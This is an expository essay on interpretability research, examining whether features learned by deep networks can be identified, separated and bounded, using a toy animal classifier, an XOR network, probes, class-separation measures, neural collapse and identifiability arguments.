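# Whether learned features in deep networks can be separated and bounded

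## What it means to identify, separate and bound a feature

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cow", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the layout of the layers and a training procedure, but they don't write the rules the network follows. The procedure adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs match the training examples. Someone can inspect every weight of the finished network and still understand little about why it labeled a particular photograph "cow". Interpretability research tries to supply that explanation. Much of it starts from the idea that training gives a network *features*, which are properties of inputs, such as an edge, a horn or an angry tone, that the network represents internally and can use to produce its output.

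The idea of a feature is useful only if researchers can identify a feature, distinguish it from other features and determine its limits. Success at one of these tasks does little to guarantee success at the other two.

### A small classifier

A network might sort greyscale photographs into cats, dogs and cows. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so the input is a list of 1,024 brightness values. A first layer of 64 neurons processes that list, a second layer of 16 neurons processes the 64 results, and a last layer turns those 16 results into three scores, one per animal. The network's answer is the animal with the highest score.

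Each neuron in the first two layers does the same modest sum. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. For a whole layer, with x for the incoming list, W for the weights and b for the constants, this is

h = max(0, Wx + b).

The cut-off at zero matters, because without it any stack of layers would collapse into one weighted sum.

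The list h is the layer's *activation vector* for that photograph, or its *representation* of the photograph. A *neuron* is one coordinate of the list. A *direction* is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, along which one can measure or change an activation vector. For example, a direction might give neuron 3 a weight of 0.6, neuron 7 a weight of 0.8 and every other neuron a weight of 0. If neurons 3 and 7 have values of 3 and 1 for some photograph, the measurement along this direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Adding 0.6 to neuron 3 and 0.8 to neuron 7 raises it by exactly 1.

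A *linear readout* is a weighted sum of this kind plus a constant. The last layer has no cut-off, so the three animal scores are linear readouts of the 16 numbers. A researcher can fit another readout, such as one for horns, on photographs with the horns labelled. This is called a *linear probe*. If the probe works, the second layer carries information about horns, even though the network's training labels didn't include horns.

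### The familiar story

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the standard account of this sort of animal classifier, in which the first layers detect colours and textures, the middle layers combine these into eyes, ears and fur, and the last layer combines those into animals. Zeiler and Fergus found evidence for this account in 2014, when they built tools to visualise what the image classifier AlexNet had learned and saw edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in later ones (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

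The account's claim that a middle layer detects ears also includes three assumptions that the pictures do not establish: that "ear" is an item in that layer whichever method the researcher uses, that it is separate from "eye" and "fur", and that it covers only ears. Each assumption sets a different requirement for features.

A feature is *identified* if the network and the data determine it, so that competent methods and repeated runs recover the same one. It is *separated* if one can read and change it without reading or changing other features. It is *bounded* if one can state which inputs count as cases of it and which activation vectors carry it. These are working definitions, since the field has no agreed ones. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions of a feature remain elusive.

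A feature can be identified without being separated or bounded. Suppose a layer has two neurons that can take negative values, and it represents three features along directions 120 degrees apart. (Representing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*.) If most photographs show only one of the three features, most activation vectors fall on three rays, and any sensible method will find the same three directions. The features are then identified, but they are not separated. Moving a vector one unit along the first direction changes the readings along the other two by minus a half each, and no other choice of weights removes this interference, because two numbers cannot hold three independent readings. The features are not bounded either, because nothing on a ray marks how far out a vector must lie before the feature counts as present.

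Suppose that two neurons of the animal classifier rise and fall together with the horns in the picture and respond to nothing else. A readout can use the first neuron, the second or any weighted average of the two and get the same reading. A change along any of these directions affects only horns. Horns are therefore separated, but their direction is not unique, so two competent researchers can find different ones. It also remains unclear how long a stub must be to count as a horn. Something similar may hold in large language models. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues warn that its success does not show that it is the only structure, or the whole structure, that carries refusal.

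A boundary is the easiest of the three to get on its own, because a researcher can choose one. If the researcher picks 0.7 as a threshold, "neuron 5 above 0.7" defines an exact set of photographs and an exact set of activation vectors. But neuron 5 may be a *polysemantic neuron*, one that responds to several unrelated features, such as horns and fence posts, in which case its activation reflects both.

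Current definitions require less than this. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the network handles it. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, similarly holds that a part of a model represents a concept if it activates for instances of the concept (coactivation) and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction (functional role). A candidate can meet either definition without being unique, free of other features or sharply bounded.

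### What carries a feature

The word "feature" sometimes means a property in the picture, such as a horn, and sometimes the thing inside the network that represents it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates these meanings with a distinction from the philosophy of mind, calling the horn the *content* and whatever encodes it the *vehicle*. There are at least five competing candidates for the vehicle.

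The oldest candidate is the single neuron. Its best-known systematic support comes from network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. People mark the region of each image that shows some concept, the method finds the region where a unit of the network is most active, and the score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area. Freiesleben finds the results weak. The best examples shown score about 30%, the threshold for calling a unit a detector is 4%, and in one network up to 37 units qualify for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the affected class by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that even removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This inference is doubtful, because if the units back one another up, removing all of them might do great harm even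 though removing one would do almost nothing. The low overlaps and the large number of candidate units are still enough to cast doubt on the idea of one neuron per concept.

The second candidate is a direction. Neurons have priority over other directions only in some parts of a network. They have it right after a cut-off at zero, because the cut-off acts on each neuron separately. They don't have it in the residual stream, the running total to which the layers of a language model add their results. As Barez and colleagues explain, one could rotate the coordinates there and keep the same computation, so a feature can lie along any direction.

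A dictionary unit is one of the many directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few of these directions. Each unit is a candidate feature, and whether it is an actual feature has to be shown case by case.

Some properties can't be represented along a single line. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, so representing it faithfully takes two numbers. It would most naturally be represented by a plane, or more generally a subspace. Other properties may correspond to a region of the space, perhaps a curved one, that no set of axes describes neatly. All five candidates lie within one layer, but a feature may span several. Räz cites experiments by Yosinski and colleagues, who copied layers from one trained network to another. Freezing only part of a run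 of middle layers gave worse results than freezing the whole run, which is indirect evidence that representations are spread across several layers.

### Some features or nearly all

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that features are directions. People state it in two strengths, and the difference is easy to lose. The weak version is that many features are directions. On the strong version nearly all of them are, and an activation vector is then little more than a sum,

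h(x) ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α the strength of that feature for the input x.

The weak version is well supported. Linear probes work for a wide range of properties, pushing activation vectors along a single direction often changes behaviour in the expected way, and sparse autoencoders regularly find units that people can interpret. No number of such results would establish the strong version, because a method that looks for directions will mostly find directions. Sharkey and colleagues also cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models.

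The weak version, that many features are directions, is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether some model represents the language of its input. It is not enough for one ambitious proposal in AI safety, which is to list every feature of a model, check each for danger, and declare the model safe if none is dangerous. Under the weak version, finding a dangerous feature on the list would still be a real discovery, but finding none would show only that no dangerous feature is a direction. Concluding that the model contains nothing dangerous requires a complete list, which the strong version supplies. The proposal also requires that each feature have a meaning an inspector can judge by looking at that feature alone.

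Both premises are open to doubt. A chess program may prefer one move to another because it searched thousands of continuations and one branch came out better on average. This preference determines how the program plays, but there may be no activation vector that contains the reason for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit, meaning that the system behaves according to a rule it does not explicitly represent. Similarly, an animal may behave so as to maximise its offspring without representing that goal, and a system that pursued a harmful goal in this way would be a concern. The second premise could fail if a network kept an internal counter of how often it had repeated some step. The counter would matter to the computation but match no property of the input, so someone who examined only the inputs that activate it would see no pattern.

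Using a longer list of features does not obviously help. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six entries describe it, one for each colour and one for each shape. A bigger dictionary could instead have nine entries, one per combination, which would fit every example but obscure how the network combines colour and shape. Sharkey and colleagues note that, in the limit, this leads to one entry per data point.

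These cases show how the strong version could fail, but they do not show that it fails badly in any particular model. Today's language models may do less hidden searching than a chess program. Still, a safety guarantee depends on establishing the strong version, and so far the evidence supports only the weaker one.

### Doubts from philosophy

Philosophers of science have asked the more basic question of what would justify saying that a part of a network stands for horns.

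Räz starts from the old distinction between a concept's meaning and its extension, the things that fall under it. Methods for finding concepts in hidden layers work from samples of the extension, and a sample fits many meanings. If a neuron responds to the part of an image where a person sees a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Network dissection also chooses the best match from a fixed list of labels, which may not include the right one. TCAV helps somewhat by letting researchers supply their own examples. It takes the activation vectors of those examples and of random counterexamples, and finds the direction that best divides them. But as Freiesleben points out, if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, a direction meant to represent basketballs may represent orange instead.

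Räz (2022) concluded in the preprint *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* that our ability to identify concepts in these networks is "severely limited". The published version is slightly milder and describes the methods as unreliable but promising first steps. Räz does not deny in either version that there are concepts to find. For instance, researchers using network dissection found units that respond to airplanes in a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, although it had no label for airplanes. Räz proposes testing the methods on synthetic data and applying several imperfect methods to the same network to see whether they agree. Agreement is some evidence if the methods fail in different ways, but methods that all use the same photographs of orange basketballs can agree and still be wrong, because the photographs don't separate the ball from its color.

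*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) raises a more sweeping objection. Duede separates two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is an internal pattern with identifiable effects on what the system does, and networks trivially have those. In the relational sense, a model represents something in the world by resembling it or corresponding to it, whether in fine detail or very roughly. A linear regression is usually a fine-grained representation of this kind, because nearly every variable corresponds to some measurable aspect of the thing under study. A lattice gas, which models fluid flow as imaginary particles hopping about a grid, is a highly idealised one. It gets the large-scale flow right, but hardly any of its parts resembles a part of a fluid. Duede accepts that deep networks also represent their targets, but holds that the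 evidence only justifies placing them at the idealised end, near the lattice gas, and that nobody has good reason to assign individual aspects of the world to particular units, layers or weights.

Much of Duede's argument is that a network's layers can compose functions without composing concepts. Each layer applies a function to the output of the one before, but it does not follow that the layers build ears from edges and cats from ears. Duede suspects that this inference seems natural because people use "layer" and "level" interchangeably. One of his examples is a network that predicts the energy of chemical compounds. Its developers saw that the first layer grouped elements much as the periodic table does and that later layers tracked interactions between elements, and they concluded that the network had learned essential domain knowledge. Duede thinks they assumed what they needed to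 show.

The other main argument concerns *distributed* representation, in which every unit takes part in representing everything. Adding one training example, or running the training again, would then change what every unit contributes, so the content of any single unit looks accidental. This seems right as a point about identifying features across training runs. It is weaker as a point about one trained network, where a unit may have a definite role even if another run would have given that role to a different unit. Researchers can also measure how widely any given content is spread across units. Duede's conclusion concerns missing evidence and fine-grained correspondence with the world, so it leaves room for features in the functional sense. Those are most of what interpretability researchers are looking for, though many of them talk as if they had found the correspondence as well.

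Nefdt (2020), in *A Puzzle concerning Compositionality in Machines*, approaches the problem through language. Linguists commonly hold that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. This requires that there be meaningful parts, which Nefdt describes as "identifiable, independent, and separable entities", and knowing that it is true requires being able to say which parts they are. Nefdt argues that nobody can do this for deep networks. A network may handle new sentences as if it combined meanings, but good results show only that the *outcome* is compositional, not that the network's internal state breaks down into meaningful parts or that the network built the result from them. It may therefore be impossible to settle whether these machines work compositionally.

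Nefdt's case rests partly on back-propagation, which adjusts the weights during training and so, he argues, keeps any part from having a stable value. This no longer applies once training stops, since researchers can run the finished network on the same sentence repeatedly without changing any weights. The puzzle remains, however, and six years later *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) almost turns it into a research programme. It holds that a faithful explanation has to break a model into meaningful components, and that talk of compositionality requires a formal theory of the parts and their meanings. Nefdt raised the puzzle about language and doubted that it carries over to vision, where compositionality is less clear, though he records the philosopher Zoltán Szabó's suggestion that people may also interpret unfamiliar scenes from their parts. His partial remedy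 is to train different networks on the same data and look for structure that stays the same, which is close to a test of whether features are identified.

Williams and colleagues give the most constructive answer to these doubts. Philosophers have debated for decades what makes an internal state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and their theories differ in ways that experiments can detect. If a state's content depends on what it carries information about, a probe provides relevant evidence. If content also depends on how the system uses the state, researchers have to intervene on the state and check whether behaviour changes to match. Williams and colleagues cite Harding, who in 2023 used such criteria to develop advice on choosing probes and interventions. Harding also argued that one popular technique for erasing a property from activation vectors cannot distinguish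 the intended content from confounding content.

Research on belief in language models has benefited from exchange between philosophy and machine learning. Early studies used probes to read off whether a model "believed" a statement. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes generalised badly, and that a state doesn't count as a belief unless the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets to address the poor generalisation and ran interventions to test whether the model used the state, so an assumption about representation could now be tested and found false.

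Williams and colleagues would relax the demand that a network have one correct decomposition into features. Researchers who change the size of a sparse autoencoder get coarser or finer sets of units, and they usually treat this as a defect because they assume that one true decomposition exists. Physiologists and molecular biologists, however, divide the same animal differently, and neither division is the only correct one. Similarly, one way of dividing a network may be best for controlling its outputs and another for predicting where it will fail, so a feature that changes with the method may not be a problem. This view is reasonable for most purposes, but it conflicts with the plan to list every feature. If the right level of detail depends on what the researcher wants, "every feature" does not refer to a definite set, and nobody could say when the list was finished.

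## How layers rearrange information and separate classes

Engineers call the cut-off at zero in the animal classifier a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. The weighted sums and the ReLU affect the information in a picture differently, and a network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show the difference.

### The XOR example

The *exclusive or* (XOR) of two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear readout of the inputs can compute it. Suppose w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c were positive for (0,1) and (1,0), where XOR is 1, and zero or negative for (0,0) and (1,1), where XOR is 0. The first two values add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which must then be positive. The other two add up to the same expression, which must then be zero or negative, so no such w₁, w₂ and c exist.

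A layer of two neurons solves the problem:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Weighted sums | After the ReLU (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,−1) | (0,0) | 0 |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (1,0) | 1 |
| (1,1) | (2,1) | (2,1) | 0 |

The weighted sums place the inputs on a straight line, ordered by how many of their two values are 1. XOR is true only at the middle point, and no straight cut can separate that point from both ends. The ReLU then moves (0,−1) to (0,0), which bends the line at its midpoint so that a straight cut can separate the midpoint from the two ends.

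The layer also maps both (0,1) and (1,0) to (1,0), so x₁ can no longer be recovered from the activations. The weighted sums cause this loss, before the ReLU is applied. Solving XOR doesn't require this loss. A third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), would keep all four inputs distinct, with x₁ = h₃ and x₂ = h₁ − h₃, and the readout for XOR would still work.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove a general version of the first point. If the weighted sums keep different inputs different, they leave linear separability exactly as it was, because any readout of the sums translates into a readout of the inputs and back again. Their measure takes a target class A and the remaining examples B, draws a flat boundary with all of A on one side, and counts the members of B that even the best such boundary fails to keep out:

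s(A,B) = 1 − (fewest members of B on A's side) / (number of examples in A).

For XOR, the score rises from 0.5 before the layer to 1 after it. It starts at 0.5 because any boundary that puts (0,1) and (1,0) on one side also puts at least one of the other two inputs there. A nonlinearity can also reduce separation. If both neurons had a constant of −3, the ReLU would send all four inputs to (0,0), and no later layer could recover XOR. Wei and colleagues give conditions under which a ReLU is guaranteed to preserve and increase the separation in its input. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a layer that fails them may still improve separation.

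### Less information, but easier to read

Information theory limits what any layer can do. Write I(X;Y) for the *mutual information* between two quantities, which is the number of bits that knowing one of them reveals about the other. If a network computes Y from X, and then computes Z from Y alone, the *data processing inequality* holds:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing can lose information about the input but never add any. If the four XOR inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits, the hidden layer 1.5 bits and the output 1 bit. Information about x₁ falls from 1 bit in the input to half a bit in the hidden layer, where only (0,0) and (2,1) determine its value, and to zero in the output. Information about XOR stays at 1 bit throughout, but a linear readout can compute XOR only from the hidden layer, not from the input.

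Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the same image file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from them. They then tested ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection, by fitting a linear probe for the category after each of its 16 blocks of layers. The probes' error on new photographs was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step. Part of this improvement may have come from giving later probes more numbers to work with. Alain and Bengio reduced each channel of a layer to a single number, so a probe had 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the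 last.

In the same paper, Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small network for handwritten digits before training, when all its weights were random. The error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, and the first ReLU contributed most of the gain. Probe results therefore need careful interpretation, because random weighted sums followed by a cut-off can make a property easier to read even though no training has favoured it.

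A probe can therefore fail to find horns in the first layer of the animal classifier even when that layer contains the information. Two inputs fully determine their XOR, for example, but no linear readout can compute it from them. If a probe first succeeds in the second layer, the first layer may still have done nearly all the work of locating the horns and left the result in a form the probe could not read. Random mixing may also have made the horns readable, as it did for the digits, or the probe may have learned the task itself, which is why researchers run controls on their probes.

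Extra width and depth usually make classes easier to separate linearly. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) reports that a hidden layer with more neurons than the data have dimensions is likely to raise linear separability, and that adding layers can also raise it. But depth doesn't always help. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) applies linear probes to networks of logic gates trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs. In randomly wired networks, the probes hardly improved after the early layers and then slowly got worse. They improved steadily in a redesigned network in which every layer also receives the original input. This network is no longer the simple chain that the inequality describes, so a layer can hold information that the previous layer lost, though never more than the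 input contains.

### A different linear map in each region

In the XOR network, only the first neuron is on when x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 1, so the output is x₁ + x₂. When the sum is above 1, both neurons are on and the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂. When it is below 0, both are off and the output is 0. These cases divide the input plane into three regions with a different linear map in each, and the output forms a ridge along the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.

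In any ReLU network, once you know which neurons are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to one set of weighted sums plus constants. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a region. The animal classifier has 80 neurons with a cut-off, so it could have up to 2⁸⁰ patterns, or about 10²⁴. Within one region, the inputs classified as "cow" form a convex set, which has no dents or holes, but the set of all inputs classified as "cow" may not be convex.

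Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, propose to look for features in these local maps instead of in activation vectors. For a given input they take the *Jacobian* J of some part of the network, which is the table of how fast each output of that part changes with each of its inputs, and they add up the rows:

μ = Jᵀ1,

where 1 stands for a column of ones. They call μ a *centroid*, because one can describe the regions as cells arranged around such points, although a centroid may lie outside its own cell. In the XOR network μ is (1,1) on one side of the ridge and (−1,−1) on the other. The hypothesis is that features are directions among the centroids. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have no exact regions of this kind, but they do have Jacobians, so the calculation carries over.

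They object that an activation direction can be readable yet have no effect on later layers. This is clearly right, since the next layer could multiply differences along it by zero. They also argue that if a network represents two groups of inputs as distinct features, the groups must be linearly separable at some layer. The proof of this is less convincing because it assumes that some single neuron is on for one group and off for the other. In the XOR network, neither hidden neuron does that, yet the two together distinguish the groups perfectly.

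An experiment with colour provides better support. Walker and colleagues tinted small pictures of clothing with one of ten colours and varied how strongly the colour correlated with the type of garment. They trained networks to name the garment, then tried to read the colour with linear probes. They could read it from activation vectors even when it was useless for the task, but from centroids only to the extent that it was useful. If this holds more widely, centroids would help with the problem that probes find information the network ignores.

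A centroid also leaves out a lot of information. In the XOR network, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.4) have the same centroid because they lie on the same slope, although the network outputs 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Adding up the rows also lets effects cancel, so a pixel that raises the cat score exactly as much as it lowers the dog score contributes nothing to the centroid. Each region also has a radius, which helps determine where the region ends, but Walker and colleagues leave the radii to future research. For now, their proposal is more useful for determining whether a network uses a property than how far the feature extends.

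### Measuring class separation

Most research on the effects of depth has tracked classes, because the labels come with the data and researchers don't have to define the features first. *Class separation* is how far apart the activation vectors of different classes lie. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results can disagree with each other and with linear probes.

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced the *generalized discrimination value* (GDV). It begins by rescaling each neuron so that its values have mean zero and standard deviation one half. With N neurons, K classes, d(Cₖ) for the average distance between two members of class k, and d(Cₖ, Cₘ) for the average distance between a member of class k and a member of class m,

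GDV = (1/√N) × [ (1/K) Σₖ d(Cₖ) − (2/(K(K−1))) Σₖ﹤ₘ d(Cₖ, Cₘ) ].

The first term is the average distance within classes and the second is the average distance between them. Randomly shuffled labels give a value of 0, and well-separated clusters give values towards −1. The rescaling and the factor 1/√N make layers of different widths comparable.

The other common measure is a ratio of variances,

C = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B).

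Here Tr(Σ_W) is the average squared distance of activation vectors from the mean of their own class, and Tr(Σ_B) is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. A small C means tight classes that lie far apart. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use a close relative,

D = Tr(SS_W SS_B⁺),

where SS_W and SS_B are the matrices of within-class and between-class variation and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for division when a matrix has no true inverse. D counts the spread within classes only along directions in which the class means differ.

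In the XOR network, a linear readout of the hidden layer makes no mistakes, even though these measures indicate poor class separation. The GDV of the inputs is about +0.29, since members of the same class lie farther apart than members of different classes. After the hidden layer it is about −0.08, barely better than shuffled labels would give. C is 10 and D is 2, so on either measure the classes still overlap heavily.

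In larger networks the GDV does not always improve from the first layer. Schilling and colleagues trained 15-layer networks on three datasets of increasing difficulty. On handwritten digits, the GDV improved from the first layer onward. On pictures of clothing it did not improve for two layers, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs it did not improve for five and sometimes got worse. They suggest that harder data need some preparatory mixing before the classes can separate. They also found that CIFAR-10 networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers followed the same curve, so the third layer of a shallow network separated the classes about as well as the third layer of a deep one.

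A layer may also score well without having separated the classes itself. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (Waagen, Rainey and colleagues, 2019) measured separation by joining all the examples of two classes into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counting the links between different classes. The score runs from about 0 for mixed classes to 1 for separate ones. For handwritten digits, every pair of classes scored above 0.9 in the raw pixels. For CIFAR-10 photographs, the pairs ranged from 0.05 to 0.8, with cats and dogs among the hardest to separate. In networks with random weights, these scores stayed almost unchanged until the narrow final layer, because random weighted sums roughly preserve distances when there are enough of them. After training on the digits, the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, still showed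 no significant gain over their random starting state. A researcher who looked only at the trained network would have seen well-separated digits in all of these layers and could have wrongly credited training for it.

### The law of data separation

He and Su found a surprisingly regular pattern. They trained networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers on pictures of clothing, with three different training methods, and calculated D for the training pictures after every layer. Its logarithm fell in an almost perfectly straight line (the correlations with depth were −0.997 or stronger), so that

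Dₗ ≈ ρˡ D₀

for layer l and some constant ρ below 1. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818. Each layer removed about 18% of what the layer before had left, and D halved every three and a half layers. The pattern was absent at the start of training, when the early layers improved faster, and it emerged as the later layers caught up.

The name "law" now looks too strong, and He and Su themselves reported exceptions. The pattern disappeared without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the activations during training, and was absent from the language model BERT. In residual networks, which add each block's output to a running total, it held from block to block but not from layer to layer.

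Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, found that as many networks break the pattern of equal steps as follow it, and identified the conditions for each. They varied the strength of the nonlinearity by changing how much the neurons shrink negative sums, from not at all (a linear network) to all the way to zero (an ordinary ReLU). They also varied the noise in training, for example by corrupting labels or switching neurons off at random. The last layers did most of the separating when the nonlinearity was strong and there was little noise, and the first layers did when the nonlinearity was weak and there was a lot of noise. Equal steps appeared between these extremes, and the networks that showed them also had the best test accuracy.

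Shi and colleagues compare this to a row of blocks joined by springs on a rough floor. Pulling the last block stretches mostly the springs near it, because of friction, and shaking the row spreads the stretch out. The equations for the blocks reproduce the curves of real networks well, but they describe whole layers and do not derive the pattern from how individual weights change in training.

*Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for the simpler case of deep networks with no nonlinearity. The proof assumes training examples that are nearly at right angles to one another, fewer examples than input dimensions, and weights of a kind that gradient descent tends to find. Each weight matrix then amplifies one direction per class and shrinks most others to ε times their length or less. Variance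 scales with the square of length, so each layer multiplies the ratio C by roughly ε²/n^(1/L), where n is the number of examples per class and L is the number of layers. With ε = 0.3, 100 examples per class and six layers, C falls to about 4% of its previous value at each layer.

Weighted sums cannot make anything linearly readable that was not linearly readable before, so in these linear networks class separation improves by a steady factor at every layer while linear readability does not improve. Wang and colleagues saw a similar split in an 8-layer ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10. The first few layers brought linear probes close to perfect accuracy on the training photographs, and the later ones mainly compressed each class. When they replaced the last five layers with linear ones, the classes were still compressed much as before. This suggests that nonlinearity, which He and Su had thought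 crucial to their law, matters mostly in the early layers.

He and Su also argue that if every layer makes an equal and small contribution, a few neurons in a single layer are unlikely to explain a prediction, and researchers should interpret all the layers together. Their point about single layers is plausible for predictions, but it implies little about features. A neuron in the sixth layer could respond only to horns even if the layer as a whole contributed no more than its usual share to the distance between cows and dogs.

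### Neural collapse

In the last layer before the output, the activation vectors of each class can be squeezed almost to a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers that had already stopped making errors on the training data. The vectors of each class moved closer to their class mean until the variation within the class was negligible, an effect they named *neural collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) summarises two further regularities that accompany it. The class means spread out until they are all equally far from one another, and the weights of the final readout line up with them. For cats, dogs and cows, the three means would form an equilateral triangle, and every training photograph of a cow would produce nearly the same 16 numbers.

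The evidence that neural collapse explains why networks do well on new data is poor, although that possibility is partly why theorists have studied it so much. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a network trained on CIFAR-10 can collapse on its training photographs but not on the test photographs. It also describes several settings in which networks that collapsed more in training performed worse, both on new data of the same kind and on new tasks. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, argue that good generalisation depends on features that different classes share, and that a network which pulls the classes too far apart will overfit.

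Theorists have since tried to explain why collapse occurs. Earlier proofs mostly treated the last layer's activation vectors as free variables that training could place anywhere, which ignores the data and the earlier layers. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption and derive approximate collapse as the end point of gradual compression, but only for linear networks and nearly orthogonal data. They cite follow-up work that extends these results to networks of two or three ReLU layers, and to networks with nonlinear layers followed by at least two linear ones.

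### From separated classes to separated features

A single layer can separate classes while merging the features behind them, so well-separated classes do not guarantee separated features. In the XOR network, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are separate features, but no linear readout of them can tell the two classes apart. After the hidden layer, a linear readout can tell the classes apart perfectly, but x₁ and x₂ can no longer be recovered.

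Neural collapse does the same thing on a larger scale. Suppose some of the cows in the training photographs have horns and some do not. In a fully collapsed last layer, both kinds have the same activation vector, so the difference is lost, however well the layer separates cows from dogs. The layer that best separates the classes is therefore likely to be the worst one for detecting horns. Horns may still be detectable two layers earlier, and the collapse is less complete on new photographs.

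Engineers who reuse networks for new tasks have run into this problem. A common method is to train a network with a few extra layers at the end, called a projection head, and then remove them. Wang and colleagues propose that this helps because the final layers compress the classes most. Other studies have found that networks with less collapse transfer better. A new task may depend on differences that the network did not need to keep in order to predict the old labels.

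The inference also fails for networks trained without labels. Schilling and colleagues measured the GDV in *deep belief networks*, stacks of layers that learn one at a time to model their input. On handwritten digits, the classes moved steadily apart for about 30 layers and then began to merge. The digits 0, 1 and 6 separated faster than 4, 7 and 9, which look more alike. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes a similar effect for a learning rule modelled on the brain, which uses the order in which images appear instead of labels. Linear readout of object classes improved with depth until it levelled off, and it got worse when the researchers shuffled the order of the images.

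A network that separates digits without labels seems to have picked up something real about digits, but this may be only that images of the same digit resemble one another. A network can exploit such clusters without having a feature for "seven" or for the horizontal stroke at the top of a seven. Class separation describes distances between groups of activation vectors, and many different sets of features are compatible with the same distances. For example, rotating all the activation vectors of a layer together leaves every distance and the ratio C unchanged, but each neuron now measures a mixture of what the neurons measured before. C therefore cannot be used to determine which directions are the features.

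## When training determines the features

The network's outputs can't settle which directions are the features either. Suppose a layer without a cut-off produces the activation vector h, and the next layer multiplies h by the weights W. Take any invertible matrix M, which is a change of coordinates that another matrix, M⁻¹, can undo. A second network could produce Mh and multiply it by WM⁻¹. Because

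(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh,

the two networks give the same output for every input, and a training procedure that scores only outputs scores them equally. Research on *identifiability* asks how much of this freedom the data and the training objective leave, and whether what is left is harmless.

### A rotation that changes every neuron

Suppose photographs of cows vary in two *latent factors*, variables that generated the data and that a network may or may not represent. Here they are horn length z₁ and coat darkness z₂. One network has a neuron for each, so that h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = z₂, and computes its output as 3h₁ + h₂. Rotating its layer by 45 degrees gives a second network:

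h₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

h₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

output = √2 h₁′ + 2√2 h₂′

This output simplifies to (z₁ − z₂) + 2(z₁ + z₂) = 3z₁ + z₂, as before. A cow with z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1 gets a 7 from both networks. But both neurons of the second network respond to both factors, so someone who inspected them one at a time would not find a neuron for horns alone or for coats alone.

The rotation has destroyed no information, since the equal mixture (h₁′ + h₂′)/√2 still gives z₁ exactly. A linear probe trained on photographs with measured horns would find this mixture. The rotation therefore doesn't matter to a researcher who has horn measurements, but it is a serious problem for one who hopes to read the features off the neurons. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. If the evidence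 consists only of outputs, the two networks are in the same class.

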